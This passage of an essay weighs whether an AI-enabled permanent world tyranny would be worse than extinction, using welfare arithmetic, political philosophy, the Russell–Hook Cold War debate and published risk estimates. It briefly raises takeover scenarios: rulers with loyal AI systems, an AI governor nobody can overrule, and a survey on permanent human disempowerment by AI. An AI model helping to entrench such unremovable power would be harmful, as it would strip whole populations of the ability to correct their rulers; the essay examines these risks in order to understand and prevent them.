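How soon we would correct a mistake is therefore crucial, and history is not a clear guide to it. Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies less than fifty years after the first organised campaign against it began. But Aristotle had defended slavery more than two thousand years before that campaign. If our worst mistake would take as long to notice, even a thousand-year regime would end before it had prevented us from correcting it.

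A person who cares only about people now alive may reach a different ranking again. Bostrom observes that if we define a desirable future by the interests of people alive today, an eighty-year delay in reaching it would itself be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would be dead by then. He leaves open whether to define it that way. On that definition, an attack that set civilisation back by a lifetime would be a permanent loss, even if later generations recovered completely.

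## Whether a tyranny could be worse than extinction

Some researchers doubt that extinction is the worst of the five cases, even though it kills everyone and leaves nobody to recover. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) suggests that a long future under an especially brutal world regime "could arguably be worse than complete extinction". The report, which a group of Oxford researchers wrote with funding from Finland's foreign ministry, makes this suggestion at the end of a short passage on global totalitarianism and gives no argument for it.

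The reason 80,000 Hours gives for thinking such a regime as bad as extinction or worse is that its subjects, perhaps billions of them, would lead terrible lives with little hope of anything better. An earlier version of its profile gave a different reason, the loss of a good future. Extinction loses all of that same future, so this loss can make a tyranny as bad as extinction but no worse. A tyranny can be worse only if the lives people lead under it are terrible.

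### How terrible the lives would have to be

Extinction leaves nobody to be happy or unhappy, so a tyranny is worse only if the lives in it are, taken together, worse than no lives at all. In WELLBYs, the average life would have to fall below the neutral point. If people would otherwise rate their lives 7 and the neutral point is 2, repression would have to lower the average rating by more than 5 points, compared with the earlier guess of one point for a harsh regime.

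A regime could also get there by making some of its subjects extremely miserable. Suppose a share *x* of them live *m* points below neutral and the rest live *h* points above it. The total is negative when

*x* × *m* > (1 − *x*) × *h*.

Suppose people outside the prison camps rate their lives 6 and prisoners rate theirs 0. If the neutral point is 2, more than two-thirds of the population would have to be in the camps for the regime to be worse than extinction. If the neutral point is 5, more than one-sixth would be enough. If it is 0, no regime could be worse than extinction, because nobody can score below zero.

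That last result probably comes from a defect in the scale, since someone with a wretched job and someone in a torture cell may both answer 0. If a year of torture cancels 25 years of life at 6, then *m* is 100 and the camps need to hold just under 4 percent of the population. So the claim depends mostly on how bad the worst lives can get, which life-satisfaction surveys cannot measure.

### Rulers who want their subjects to suffer

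A ruler with obedient machines needs less of the terror that past regimes used to remake people, so torture on a huge scale would probably continue only if he wanted it for its own sake.

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that some rulers enjoy making people suffer. They describe malevolence by four overlapping traits: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. After the 1944 plot to kill him, Hitler had the plotters' hangings filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film repeatedly. Speer was an unreliable witness, however, and the claim that Mao enjoyed watching torture comes from the Chang and Halliday biography, which many China scholars distrust.

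Their worst case is a Hitler or a Stalin with a loyal AI, a digital copy of his mind that never dies, and nobody left to restrain him. But most of their historical evidence is a correlation between leaders' cruelty and great atrocities, and they acknowledge that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Extremist ideology or political chaos might explain more of the atrocities than cruelty does. Leaders also differ. Juan Carlos of Spain and Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, both rose within autocracies and then loosened them.

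Ideological belief, like sadism, can make people want others to suffer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* says fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* adds that fanatics may think it morally good to make wrongdoers suffer, and may count everyone outside their creed as a wrongdoer. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contrasts fanatics with pure conquerors, who would have no reason to torment anyone for ever. If that is right, only a small proportion of lock-ins would be worse than extinction, because the ruler would have to be both impossible to remove and cruel beyond any practical purpose.

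Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, examines how human decisions about AI could lead to outcomes at least as bad as extinction. Martin rates expansionist totalitarianism moderate to high in severity and low in plausibility, and AI-driven war high in severity and moderate in plausibility. The spread of dangerous weapons to small groups is part of a broader category, social decay, which Martin rates more plausible but mostly less severe. Martin describes the scores as first intuitions. They also can't show whether tyranny could be worse than extinction, because "severity" in the report means the chance that a scenario ends in existential catastrophe, so certain extinction and certain eternal torture would both score 10 out of 10.

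### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but that the difference between the two wars is very much greater. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for a billion more, so killing the last 1 percent could prevent nearly all of human history. The Global Priorities Project points out that Parfit seems to assume the survivors rebuild completely. It also warns against overconfidence in his argument, since people can reasonably reject the ethics behind it.

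A permanent tyranny can be added as a fourth outcome. Suppose nobody dies in a war, but a regime rules 8 billion people for a million years and lowers their life satisfaction from 7 to 6, on a scale where 2 is neutral. Suppose also that the same number of people would have lived without the regime. The loss is then 8,000 trillion WELLBYs, compared with 40,000 trillion for extinction. The loss from the war that kills 99 percent is about 15 trillion, if the population grows back at 1 percent a year and the missing people count as a loss until it does. The tyranny is therefore hundreds of times worse than that war and a fifth as bad as extinction. It becomes worse than extinction only if it lowers life satisfaction by more than 5 points, to below the neutral point.

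### People who do not yet exist

Those sums all assume total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of happiness minus suffering, whoever the people are. In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, Karnofsky asks whether preventing extinction is like saving 8 billion lives (the number of people alive now), 80 billion (the number over the next ten generations), or 625 quadrillion (one estimate of how many people could ever be born). A total utilitarian has to choose the largest figure.

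A crowded tyranny is the hard case for total utilitarians. A free world of 8 billion people living 5 points above neutral produces 40 billion WELLBYs a year. A regime that bred 100 billion subjects and kept them half a point above neutral would produce 50 billion, so a total utilitarian has to prefer it. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

People with person-affecting views avoid this conclusion, because they hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. To them, extinction is bad because 8 billion people die, and people who are never born lose nothing. But a world tyranny changes who meets whom and when they have children, so a subject born in its fifth century would never have existed without it. If that person's life is worth living, the regime has not made them worse off. On a strict person-affecting view, then, a tyranny whose subjects have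 lives worth living harms nobody born after the first few generations, however long it lasts. Most people find that as hard to accept as the crowded tyranny.

A common middle position, known as the asymmetry, holds that a couple has no duty to have a child just because the child would be happy, but has a strong reason not to conceive one whose life would be nothing but pain. On this view, every miserable birth under a tyranny adds to its harm. If one subject in a hundred lives 2 points below neutral, it would take about 9,000 years for their misery to equal the loss from 8 billion deaths.

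But free societies contain miserable people too. If happy births never make up for miserable ones, any world that lasts long enough, even a good one, becomes worse than extinction. Someone who wants to keep the asymmetry can let happy lives cancel out miserable ones without treating happy lives as a reason to create anybody. On that view, though, a regime with a few camps and many tolerable lives is no longer worse than extinction either.

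Suffering-focused ethics gives relieving suffering priority over creating happiness. A moderate version gives suffering more weight than happiness. In the regime with prisoners at 0, everyone else at 6 and a neutral point of 2, if a tenth of the subjects are prisoners, the regime is worse than extinction when suffering weighs more than 18 times as much as happiness. If a hundredth are prisoners, suffering has to weigh more than about 200 times as much.

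In the extreme version of the suffering-focused view, only suffering counts, so a painless end to all life is better than any future that contains pain. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this objection in 1958, imagining a ruler who could destroy humanity instantly and would have a duty to do it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* suggests that factory farming plausibly caused a large part of all the suffering in history, with about 70 billion land animals killed for meat in 2020. Many of those animals lived in free countries, so the objection is not limited to tyrannies. Holders of suffering-focused views usually answer that killing everyone would violate people's wishes and rights. That is a good answer, but it relies on something besides suffering, and someone defending the tolerable tyranny's subjects can use it too.

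### A regime of terror and a tolerable one

A "world tyranny" could be a regime whose subjects have enough to eat and can marry and work, but can change nothing about how they are governed. It could also be one in which torture and terror are part of ordinary life. The table puts life satisfaction at 6 points under the first and 1 under the second, with a neutral point of 2. In the table, both regimes last a thousand years and rule 8 billion people, and nothing follows them. The figures for the attacks count only the years of life lost by the people killed. The last row counts only years lived below the neutral point.

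| Loss in trillions of WELLBYs | Severe attack | Catastrophic attack | Tolerable tyranny | Tyranny of terror | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts, born or not | 0.002 | 0.14 | 8 | 48 | 40 |
| Only people alive now count | 0.002 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Happy births count for nothing, miserable ones count against | 0.002 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| Only suffering counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

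The tolerable tyranny is worse than either attack on the first three views, and never worse than extinction. On the view that only living people count, it is only twice as bad as the catastrophic attack, so a small change in the guess of one point could reverse that ranking. The tyranny of terror is worse than extinction in every row, only because the table sets its subjects' lives below neutral.

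For a total utilitarian, extinction would still be worse than a thousand years of terror if humanity survived the regime and then lived well for more than 200 years. The terror leaves the world 8 trillion WELLBYs below zero, and a free world of the same size makes that up in 200 years. Someone who accepts the asymmetry without the amendment cannot offset the misery with later good lives.

A regime of terror confined to one country of 500 million people for a century would cause a loss of 300 billion WELLBYs, about twice the loss from the catastrophic attack and a fifth of the loss from killing everyone now alive. 80,000 Hours similarly judges that permanent tyranny in a single country would leave a substantial fraction of humanity oppressed but would not destroy all of the future's value.

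### Whether people under tyranny want to go on living

Most people who lived under Stalin, Mao or Hitler, however, wanted to stay alive. They queued for bread, hid from the police and had children. People who fled across the Berlin Wall accepted a risk of death of around 2 percent, which is far from preferring death to life in East Germany. By their own judgement, then, most of these people had lives above the neutral point. That is good evidence against ranking any ordinary totalitarian regime as worse than extinction, and it fits the survey estimates, which put the loss from repression at a point or less.

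People's wish to go on living is weaker evidence about the worst cases. People cling to life out of fear, for their children's sake, or because their religion forbids suicide, and none of these reasons shows that their lives are good for them. A living person's wish to continue also doesn't show that it would be good to bring new people into the same conditions. Many of the prisoners who suffered most died, so survivors' accounts leave them out.

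Many people also endured these regimes because they expected them to end. According to an article on world totalitarianism on Annabaa (2020), some news gets into even the strictest states and some people get out, whereas nowhere would be outside a world regime. In the same article, Tucker Davey of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, says a fate worse than extinction would mean no freedom, no privacy and no hope of escape. But his description also fits the tolerable tyranny, and people who have lost all three may still love their families and be glad to be alive. Losing hope makes a bad life worse, but nobody has measured by how much.

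In *Has Man a Future?* (1961), the philosopher Bertrand Russell responded to some anti-communists who said they would rather see humanity end than see communism win. He argued that even if communism were as bad as its worst enemies claimed, later generations could improve it, since every dreadful tyranny so far had been reformed or swept away. Extinction would leave nobody to make such improvements. His argument assumes that tyrannies end. Caplan, on Econlib, says the deep question is whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived inherently or by accident. If AI can make a regime permanent, Russell's argument does not apply to it.

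Another of Russell's arguments does not depend on how long tyrannies last. A nuclear war would kill countless people in India and Africa who wished only to be left alone, and he denied that hating communism gave anyone the right to kill them. The same objection applies to anyone who would risk extinction to prevent a world tyranny. They may prefer death for themselves, but most of the world's 8 billion people have never said they share that preference.

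## Views that put freedom and rights before lives

Russell's objection concerns what some people may do to others, which a sum of WELLBYs leaves out. Several political philosophers begin with freedom or rights instead of welfare, and people who fear tyranny more than mass death often appeal to them. These philosophers support that view less than the appeals suggest, because most of them ranked liberty against wealth or happiness, and few said how many deaths a free society should accept.

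### Liberty before prosperity

The American philosopher John Rawls made the best-known case for putting liberty first in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His first principle gives everyone an equal claim to a set of basic liberties, and his second governs income, wealth and access to jobs. The first has lexical priority, meaning that no gain under the second principle makes up for a loss under the first. Liberty therefore "can be restricted only for the sake of liberty", a rule quoted in Pomona College's *Rawls on liberty* (2014).

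The liberties include free speech and assembly, freedom of conscience, and freedom from arbitrary arrest. Taylor explains in *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty* that the rule forbids sacrificing them for efficiency or greater total happiness. Under this rule, a dictatorship would be unjust even if it made its subjects richer than today's richest people.

Deaths are different because Rawls's list of basic liberties also includes freedom of the person, which covers protection from physical assault. Someone who dies in an attack loses that liberty and all the others, so choosing between a tyranny and an attack means weighing one loss of liberty against another. For such choices, Rawls offers only a general test, that a restriction must strengthen the whole system of liberty everyone shares. A quarantine during an outbreak could pass this test, but a regime that nobody can remove could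 not, because it would leave no such system to strengthen.

Rawls also limited the priority of liberty to reasonably favourable conditions, in which a society's wealth, institutions and skills are good enough for people to exercise the basic liberties if they have the political will. In worse conditions he allowed a society to give up some liberty for other benefits. A catastrophic attack could push a rich country into those conditions, just when its government had most reason to seize power. But even there Rawls accepted a denial of equal liberty only as a step towards a society in which everyone could enjoy it, so his view rules out permanent tyranny in those conditions too.

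Rawls's argument for the priority of liberty is the weak point of his view. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1973 that Rawls had not shown why people choosing rationally in their own interest would refuse every trade of liberty for wealth. Rawls later accepted that rational self-interest alone did not support the priority, and based it on an ideal of citizens as free and equal persons. Anyone who doesn't share that ideal has less reason to accept the priority, and the experiments in which people traded liberties for lives suggest that many people don't share it.

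### Rights as limits on action

Robert Nozick answered Rawls in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that he thought a state was legitimate only if it confined itself to protecting life, liberty, property and contract. He described rights as side-constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal.

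In one of his examples, a mob is rampaging through a town, and an official could calm it by punishing someone he knows to be innocent. If the official aims to minimise rights violations, he should punish the innocent man, because one violation prevents many. But if rights are constraints, he must not, however many other people the mob will hurt.

A constraint of this kind does not determine which outcome is worse. If a government refuses to impose a tyranny and attackers then kill 10 million people, the attackers have violated the victims' rights and the government has not. The constraint would also prohibit a government from killing innocent people to prevent a tyranny, but it would allow anyone to arrest the attackers or fight the tyrant's soldiers.

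Nozick took no position on extreme cases. In a footnote he asked whether the constraints are absolute or may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and said he hoped largely to avoid the question. In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), the philosopher Richard Arneson objects that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The difference matters here because someone can think it wrong to frame one man to save ten and still think a right can be overridden when millions of lives are at stake.

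### The mild dictator

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are free when nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. His *Republicanism* (1997) gives the example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave still depends on the master's mood and has to keep him happy. The subjects of a mild dictator are in the same position, so on Pettit's view the tolerable tyranny wrongs all of them before the ruler has done anything. An AI system that governed well but that nobody could overrule would wrong its subjects too. Life satisfaction doesn't measure this harm, because the harm lies in the relation between ruler and subject and not in how the subject feels.

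Pettit, unlike Nozick, treats freedom as a goal for the state to promote, so he can weigh one loss of freedom against another. Private people can also hold others at their mercy. If hundreds of small groups could each kill a city's population whenever they chose, everyone in those cities would be less free in Pettit's sense, even in years without an attack. He wants a state strong enough to prevent that kind of power and controlled tightly enough not to acquire it.

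By his standard, an entrenched tyranny is still usually worse. Domination is more severe the easier it is for someone to interfere and the less they risk by doing so. A ruler whom nobody can remove interferes at no risk to himself, while attackers have to hide and often die or go to prison.

In 2017 the philosopher Thomas Simpson argued that a large enough group of citizens could always combine against any individual, so nobody is ever free by Pettit's measure. This may be a serious problem for the theory in ordinary politics, but it does little to weaken the theory's objection to a lock-in, in which one ruler already has the power and the citizens can't combine.

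### Cruelty first

The political theorist Judith Shklar considered cruelty the worst thing people do to one another. In an essay on Dissent's website, she defines it as wilfully causing physical pain to a weaker being to produce anguish and fear. She observes that people mostly agree about right and wrong but differ enormously in how they rank the vices. Putting cruelty first means setting aside the believer's ranking, in which pride is the worst vice because it rejects God.

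Judith Shklar called the resulting politics the "liberalism of fear." Kaufmann writes in *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar* that it aims at no highest good and tries to avoid a highest evil that everybody knows, namely cruelty, the fear it inspires, and the fear of fear itself.

This ranking separates two regimes that Pettit's view treats as wrong in the same way. The tyranny of terror is as bad as politics can get, while the tolerable tyranny is bad, but less so if its subjects don't live in fear. Shklar would probably have distrusted this description of the tolerable tyranny. *Putting Public Cruelty First* (Invernizzi 2026) argues that cruelty takes a political form when institutions make some people weak and others powerful. A lock-in would do this as completely as any arrangement could. *Cruelty, Injustice, and the Liberalism of Fear* (Douglass 2023) disputes the common view that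 Shklar's later work on injustice applies the liberalism of fear. If that is right, she could condemn a gentle tyranny as unjust without calling it cruel.

A mass-casualty attack is cruel too, and survivors will fear another. Shklar worried more about governments than about private groups because governments had means of force and persuasion that no one else could match. AI that enabled a handful of people to kill millions would weaken that reason.

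### Security before liberty

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, just after the English Civil War. He argued that without a common power to keep them in awe, people live in a war of all against all, in constant fear of violent death, and that they should therefore give a sovereign almost unlimited authority. He wrote that the worst that happens to a people under any government is "scarce sensible" (barely noticeable) compared with the miseries of civil war.

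Hobbes compares oppressive government with the collapse of all order, which one attack need not cause. A country that has lost one person in 800 still has police and courts. He also held that subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them, and that nobody gives up the right to resist a man who comes to kill him. A regime that killed on Stalin's scale would therefore lose its claim to its victims' obedience.

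Hobbes trusted rulers partly because he thought a king's riches and strength came from his subjects, so no king could be rich or secure if his people were poor and weak. AI could remove this reason for trust, because a ruler with machines to work and fight for him doesn't have the same motive to keep his people prosperous and strong. John Locke's reply to absolutism, published in 1689, applies whether or not a ruler has such machines. He thought that submitting to an absolute ruler for protection from other people was as foolish as guarding against polecats and foxes but thinking it safe to be eaten by lions.

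The philosopher Henry Shue also begins with security but reaches a different conclusion. In *Basic Rights* (1980), he calls a right basic if people cannot enjoy any other right without it. *Security and Subsistence*, a summary of one chapter, lists murder, torture and assault among the things the right to physical security protects against. People cannot enjoy a right to speak if anyone may beat them for speaking. Subsistence is basic for the same reason. An article on the Oxford University Press blog draws the conclusion that "there are no functioning political rights for the prematurely dead".

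Human rights law has a similar order of priority. In an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a government suspend free speech, assembly and elections as far as the emergency strictly requires, but never the right to life, the ban on torture or freedom of conscience.

In *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers how Shue's point affects the usual defence of liberty, which holds that a brave people can choose more danger for the sake of more freedom. That choice makes sense if security is one good among several, but not if rights are worthless without it. Security comes in degrees, though, and people in every free country still vote and argue even though some murders happen there. Shue's point therefore defeats the usual defence only when violence is so common that it stops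 people from using their other rights.

Shue's argument also counts against tyranny. Reason's *Wrong about Rights*, a hostile review, notes that Shue considers political participation a basic right because he thinks people need it to guarantee their security and subsistence. A dictator may keep his subjects safe and fed, but only as a favour he can withdraw.

Woodward (2002) argues in *Shue on Basic Rights* that guaranteeing basic rights to everyone would require a world government, and that a government with that much coercive power would undermine other rights Shue's theory protects. People who want to prevent AI-enabled attacks everywhere face the same difficulty.

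### The worse outcome and the forbidden act

These arguments tend to conflate the claim that tyranny is a worse outcome than a given number of deaths with the claim that a government may not impose tyranny to prevent those deaths. A person can believe either without the other. Most people think five deaths are worse than one, but also that a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to give his organs to five dying patients. In the same way, someone may think 800 million deaths would be worse than a century of dictatorship but deny that a government may set up the dictatorship to prevent them. Someone else may think a world tyranny would be worse than 800 million deaths but deny that anyone may kill 800 million people to stop it.

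Only the first claim bears on severity. One way to judge it separately is to consider a historian opening the archives of a vanished country. She knows that the country suffered either a century of tyranny or an attack that killed 2% of its people, and she can't change what happened. If she hopes it was the attack, she thinks the tyranny is worse, and vice versa. Her answer may well differ from the one she would give as a minister deciding whether to sign a decree.

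### Raising the number of deaths

Suppose the government of a country of 500 million people knows that attackers will strike. It can stop them only by abolishing elections and watching everyone, under a regime that nobody could remove for a hundred years. The regime would have no camps and would lower life satisfaction by one point. Counting births, about 1.2 billion people would live under it for some part of their lives. All the victims of the attack would come from the same country.

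At 10,000 deaths, almost nobody would accept the regime. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, and nobody proposes abolishing elections to prevent those deaths. At 10 million deaths, or one person in 50, the choice is harder. People who fled across the Berlin Wall accepted about that risk of death. Britain lost between 1.5 and 2 percent of its population in the First World War. It postponed a general election during the war but held one, with a much larger electorate, within weeks of the armistice.

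None of the six writers considered this case, so the table applies the principles they did state.

| View | Which is worse, the regime or 10 million deaths? | May the government impose the regime? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | The regime, as an injustice | No | Deaths on a scale that ends free institutions, if the regime then leads back to them |
| Nozick | No ranking | No | Perhaps a catastrophe, but he gives no number |
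| Pettit | The regime | No | An attack that leaves the survivors at the mercy of armed groups |
| Shklar | Probably the deaths, if the regime is never cruel | Probably not, since such power tends to become cruel | Strong evidence that it would stay gentle |
| Hobbes | The deaths | Yes | A regime that kills its subjects or cannot protect them |
| Shue | The regime, since nobody under it has a guaranteed right | No | Attacks so frequent that nobody is secure |

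Hobbes accepts the regime however many people the attacks would kill, because he gives the sovereign the right to decide what peace requires. For most of the others, what happens to the survivors matters more than the number of dead. A hundred attacks that each killed 100,000 people, spread over many years, might persuade Shue to accept the regime more readily than one attack that killed 10 million, because people would never feel safe between attacks.

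On Pettit's measure, refusing the regime is still better even at 250 million deaths, half the country, if the survivors remain free. That seems hard to accept. His theory is about how living people should relate to one another and barely covers the value of being alive, and he did not present freedom as the only good. So a person who agrees with him about mild dictators can still hold that enough deaths would outweigh domination.

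If the attack would kill all 500 million people in the country, Rawls's rule supports accepting the regime. Refusing it would leave nobody to have liberties, while accepting it would leave people who may be free a century later, so the restriction is for the sake of liberty. A strict reading of Nozick still forbids the regime. His defenders can add a threshold above which rights give way, but then they have to explain why a government may impose the regime to prevent 10,000,001 deaths but not 9,999,999. The usual answer is that many real boundaries are vague. For example, no single hair makes the difference between a bald man and one who isn't. That seems right, but it doesn't tell a government whether a particular number of deaths is above the threshold.

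Adding up welfare would not justify accepting this regime any sooner. The regime would reduce welfare by 50 billion WELLBYs, as much as 286 million deaths would, so accepting it would be justified only to prevent at least that many deaths. The threshold would be much lower only if the regime did much less harm, for instance 29 million deaths if it lowered life satisfaction by a tenth of a point. Adding up welfare would therefore justify giving up liberty easily here only if repression barely reduced welfare, contrary to what people who distrust the method often suppose.

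### Russell against Hook

During the Cold War, this choice was a real one. In 1958 Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook debated in *The New Leader*, an anti-communist magazine, whether nuclear war or Soviet rule would be worse. Hook opened in April with "Foreign Policy for Survival". The last round, in July, paired Russell's "Freedom to Survive" with Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats" (Russell Archives, *BRACERS Record Detail for 84936*, 2004). Russell argued that if Moscow refused every agreement on disarmament, the West should, as a last resort, disarm alone, even if Communists then ruled the world, and Hook disagreed.

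As in his 1961 book, Russell's argument depended on later generations improving a tyranny. He later recalled giving the example of Genghis Khan, whose rule was horrible, and his grandson Kublai, whose rule Russell admired. He also conceded that there were plenty of contrary examples in history and that his preference for hope was not a logical argument.

In his 1959 book on nuclear war, quoted in the Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter*, Russell granted that "No World is better than a Communist world" is hard to refute in the abstract. He objected to killing people who don't share that belief, such as the people of India and Africa, and this objection would stand even if Hook were right about which outcome is worse. In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell also argued that a nuclear war could not bring the freedom its advocates wanted. It might end the species or leave a few bands of plunderers,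 and at best it would produce tight despotisms that rationed every necessity. He thought dying for liberty was noble only if the death promoted it.

Hook argued his side at length in a *Partisan Review* symposium, *The Cold War and the West* (1962). He denied that nuclear war would probably destroy mankind, and he was convinced there would be no such war if the free world was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons. He also argued that surrender would not guarantee survival, because the Chinese Communists might fight the Kremlin once they had nuclear weapons.

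He also thought a Communist world would be far harder to escape than Nazi-occupied Europe. Hook observed that resistance to Hitler drew on countries that were still free, and that a Communist dictatorship sets up a false underground to trap the real one. A government with the only nuclear weapons could order a region to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. This is a lock-in argument in which a nuclear monopoly plays the role that AI plays in later versions. The threat works only if the people operating the launchers obey, a weakness that the loyal AI systems described by Finnveden and colleagues would remove.

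Hook also asked why people had been expected to die fighting Hitler if the aim was survival on any terms. This is an objection to anyone who puts survival before everything else, but not to Russell, who supported the war against Hitler. After 1945, while only the United States had the bomb, Russell favoured threatening Russia with war to bring atomic weapons under international control. He began to prefer submission when both sides could destroy the world. His ranking changed as the number of likely deaths rose, which the test above requires.

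### Jaspers and the charge of a false choice

In his book on the atom bomb, published in German in 1958, the German philosopher Karl Jaspers treated neither total destruction nor total domination as the lesser danger. He thought the bomb threatened life itself, while totalitarian rule threatened everything that made life worth living. He did not think anyone could settle the choice in advance by calculation, and he believed that people who would never risk their existence could not stay free. *Nuclear Existentialism*, a 2024 article, groups him with Hans Morgenthau and Günther Anders as thinkers preoccupied with the death of the whole species. Jaspers hoped to escape both dangers through a change of heart in every individual, which is a demanding condition for a policy. He compared the two evils only in their most complete forms, and left open what to do about a regime that dominates partly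 or a war that kills some.

Others denied that anyone had to choose between nuclear war and surrender. The editorial *The Quick and the Dead* (1958) argued that civilisation had options besides war and surrender, and that imaginative diplomacy was more likely than arms to decide its future. *Liberty or Death* criticised the American diplomat George Kennan for applying an either-or morality to nuclear weapons when he rejected it on every other question. The critic Irving Howe (1962) rejected both the anti-communist crusade, which he thought could lead to nuclear war, and calls for unilateral disarmament that hardly considered what would follow. Even Hook called it "patently absurd" to think that nuclear war and surrender were the only alternatives. He expected the balance of terror to hold until both sides accepted controlled disarmament.

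The reply is correct about policy, but it doesn't settle the question of severity. A government risks war if it keeps its weapons and conquest if it gives them up, so it still has to know how bad each would be. In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka framed the choice this way and proposed a rule for making it.

### What the end of Soviet rule settles

The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, without a nuclear war or a surrender. Those who had called the choice between the two false were right about how that conflict would end.

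Both debaters could also claim some credit. Russell had said that dreadful tyrannies are eventually reformed or swept away, and this one was. In his closing pages in *The Cold War and the West*, Hook had hoped that people under communism would win their own freedom, and had argued that a free society outside would always unsettle the Soviet regime. East Germans could watch West German television, and thousands of them left through Hungary in the summer of 1989. Hook's reputation improved, though critics had earlier portrayed his anti-communism as a moral absolutism that overrode prudence (Partisan Review, 2003).

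But Russell and Hook had disagreed about a world in which no free society was left outside, and that world never came about. The Soviet regime fell while it had richer rivals, and after Gorbachev, a leader chosen from within the party, had loosened its controls. A locked-in world regime would have no such rivals and might never choose a leader like him. So 1989 supports Russell's view of regimes like the Soviet one, but it is almost no evidence about Hook's nuclear monopoly. Even with rivals abroad, communist parties kept power in China, Vietnam and North Korea.

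The outcome also doesn't show that relying on nuclear weapons was safe. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the chance of avoiding one for forty years would still have been about two in three. At 3 percent a year, it would have been about 30 percent. Russell warned in 1961 that radar operators had already mistaken flocks of birds, and once the moon, for Soviet missiles, and that a war that is unlikely in any one month becomes almost certain over enough months. Hook predicted a peaceful ending, but it could also have happened by luck if Russell was right about the danger.

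## Published estimates of how likely each outcome is

Russell's point that small monthly risks add up applies to tyranny and mass-casualty attacks as well as to nuclear war, but only if someone can estimate those risks. Forecasters and biosecurity specialists have published several estimates for attacks. There are very few for a tyranny that nobody can remove, and each is the guess of one person or a small group.

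### Estimates for tyranny

Caplan's 5 percent is for a world totalitarian government that arises within a thousand years and lasts at least another thousand. He also gives conditional estimates, which 80,000 Hours quotes. He puts the probability at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 percent if it falls to one. Cheap genetic tests for personality would lower the 5 percent to 3 percent if people stayed free to make their own reproductive choices, and raise it to 10 percent if governments regulated the technology heavily.

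These conditional figures are more informative than his overall 5 percent estimate. Under Caplan's estimates, lasting tyranny is 250 times as likely with a single world state as with at least as many countries as today. The estimates also imply that he gives a single world state at most a 20 percent chance, because 25 percent of any higher figure would exceed 5 percent. He admitted that his answer involved guesswork and wrote on Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the prospect.

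80,000 Hours estimates the risk of entrenched tyranny over roughly the next century at about 0.3 percent, or roughly 1 in 330. This is the product of three guesses: a 25 percent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 percent chance that a leader or group tries it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. An earlier version of its profile reportedly gave about 1 in 30,000 for a totalitarian regime that controls the world indefinitely. The two figures may not describe the same event, since the later profile also discusses a regime that entrenches itself in one large country.

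Multiplying guesses makes the reasoning easy to check but compounds the errors. Doubling all three guesses gives 1 in 40, and halving them gives about 1 in 2,560. The 5 percent is the most doubtful guess. 80,000 Hours set it low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, but autocracies sometimes help each other, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War. The 5 percent also assumes that the technology already works and someone is using it to stay in power. Raising the chance that such an attempt succeeds to 50 percent would put the total risk at about 3 percent.

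Ord's *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century, but gives no separate figure for tyranny. Other researchers have asked about related outcomes that are easier to define. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median AI expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two, China and Russia, through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the other eight would have joined them by then. Anyone can check this forecast in 2040 against a published index of democracy. But it covers more than entrenched tyranny, because an authoritarian government need not be totalitarian and can lose power.

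Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, with 362 responses. About 46 percent of respondents expected that only two or three actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, which would make tyranny easier. The other 54 percent expected that dozens of states and private groups would be able to, which would make attacks easier. About 61 percent of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 and over. The council did not ask how likely tyranny was.

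In another survey, from February 2026, 59 people invited to a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. This figure combines the death of everyone with rule by AI systems, and perhaps with rule by a human tyrant, so it can't be used as an estimate for either tyranny or mass-casualty attacks. The invitees already worked on these dangers and were probably more worried than other experts. Nearly three-quarters wanted more resources spent on preventing humans from using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. This shows that they think the problem is neglected, but it doesn't show how likely they think such a takeover is.

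### Estimates for attacks

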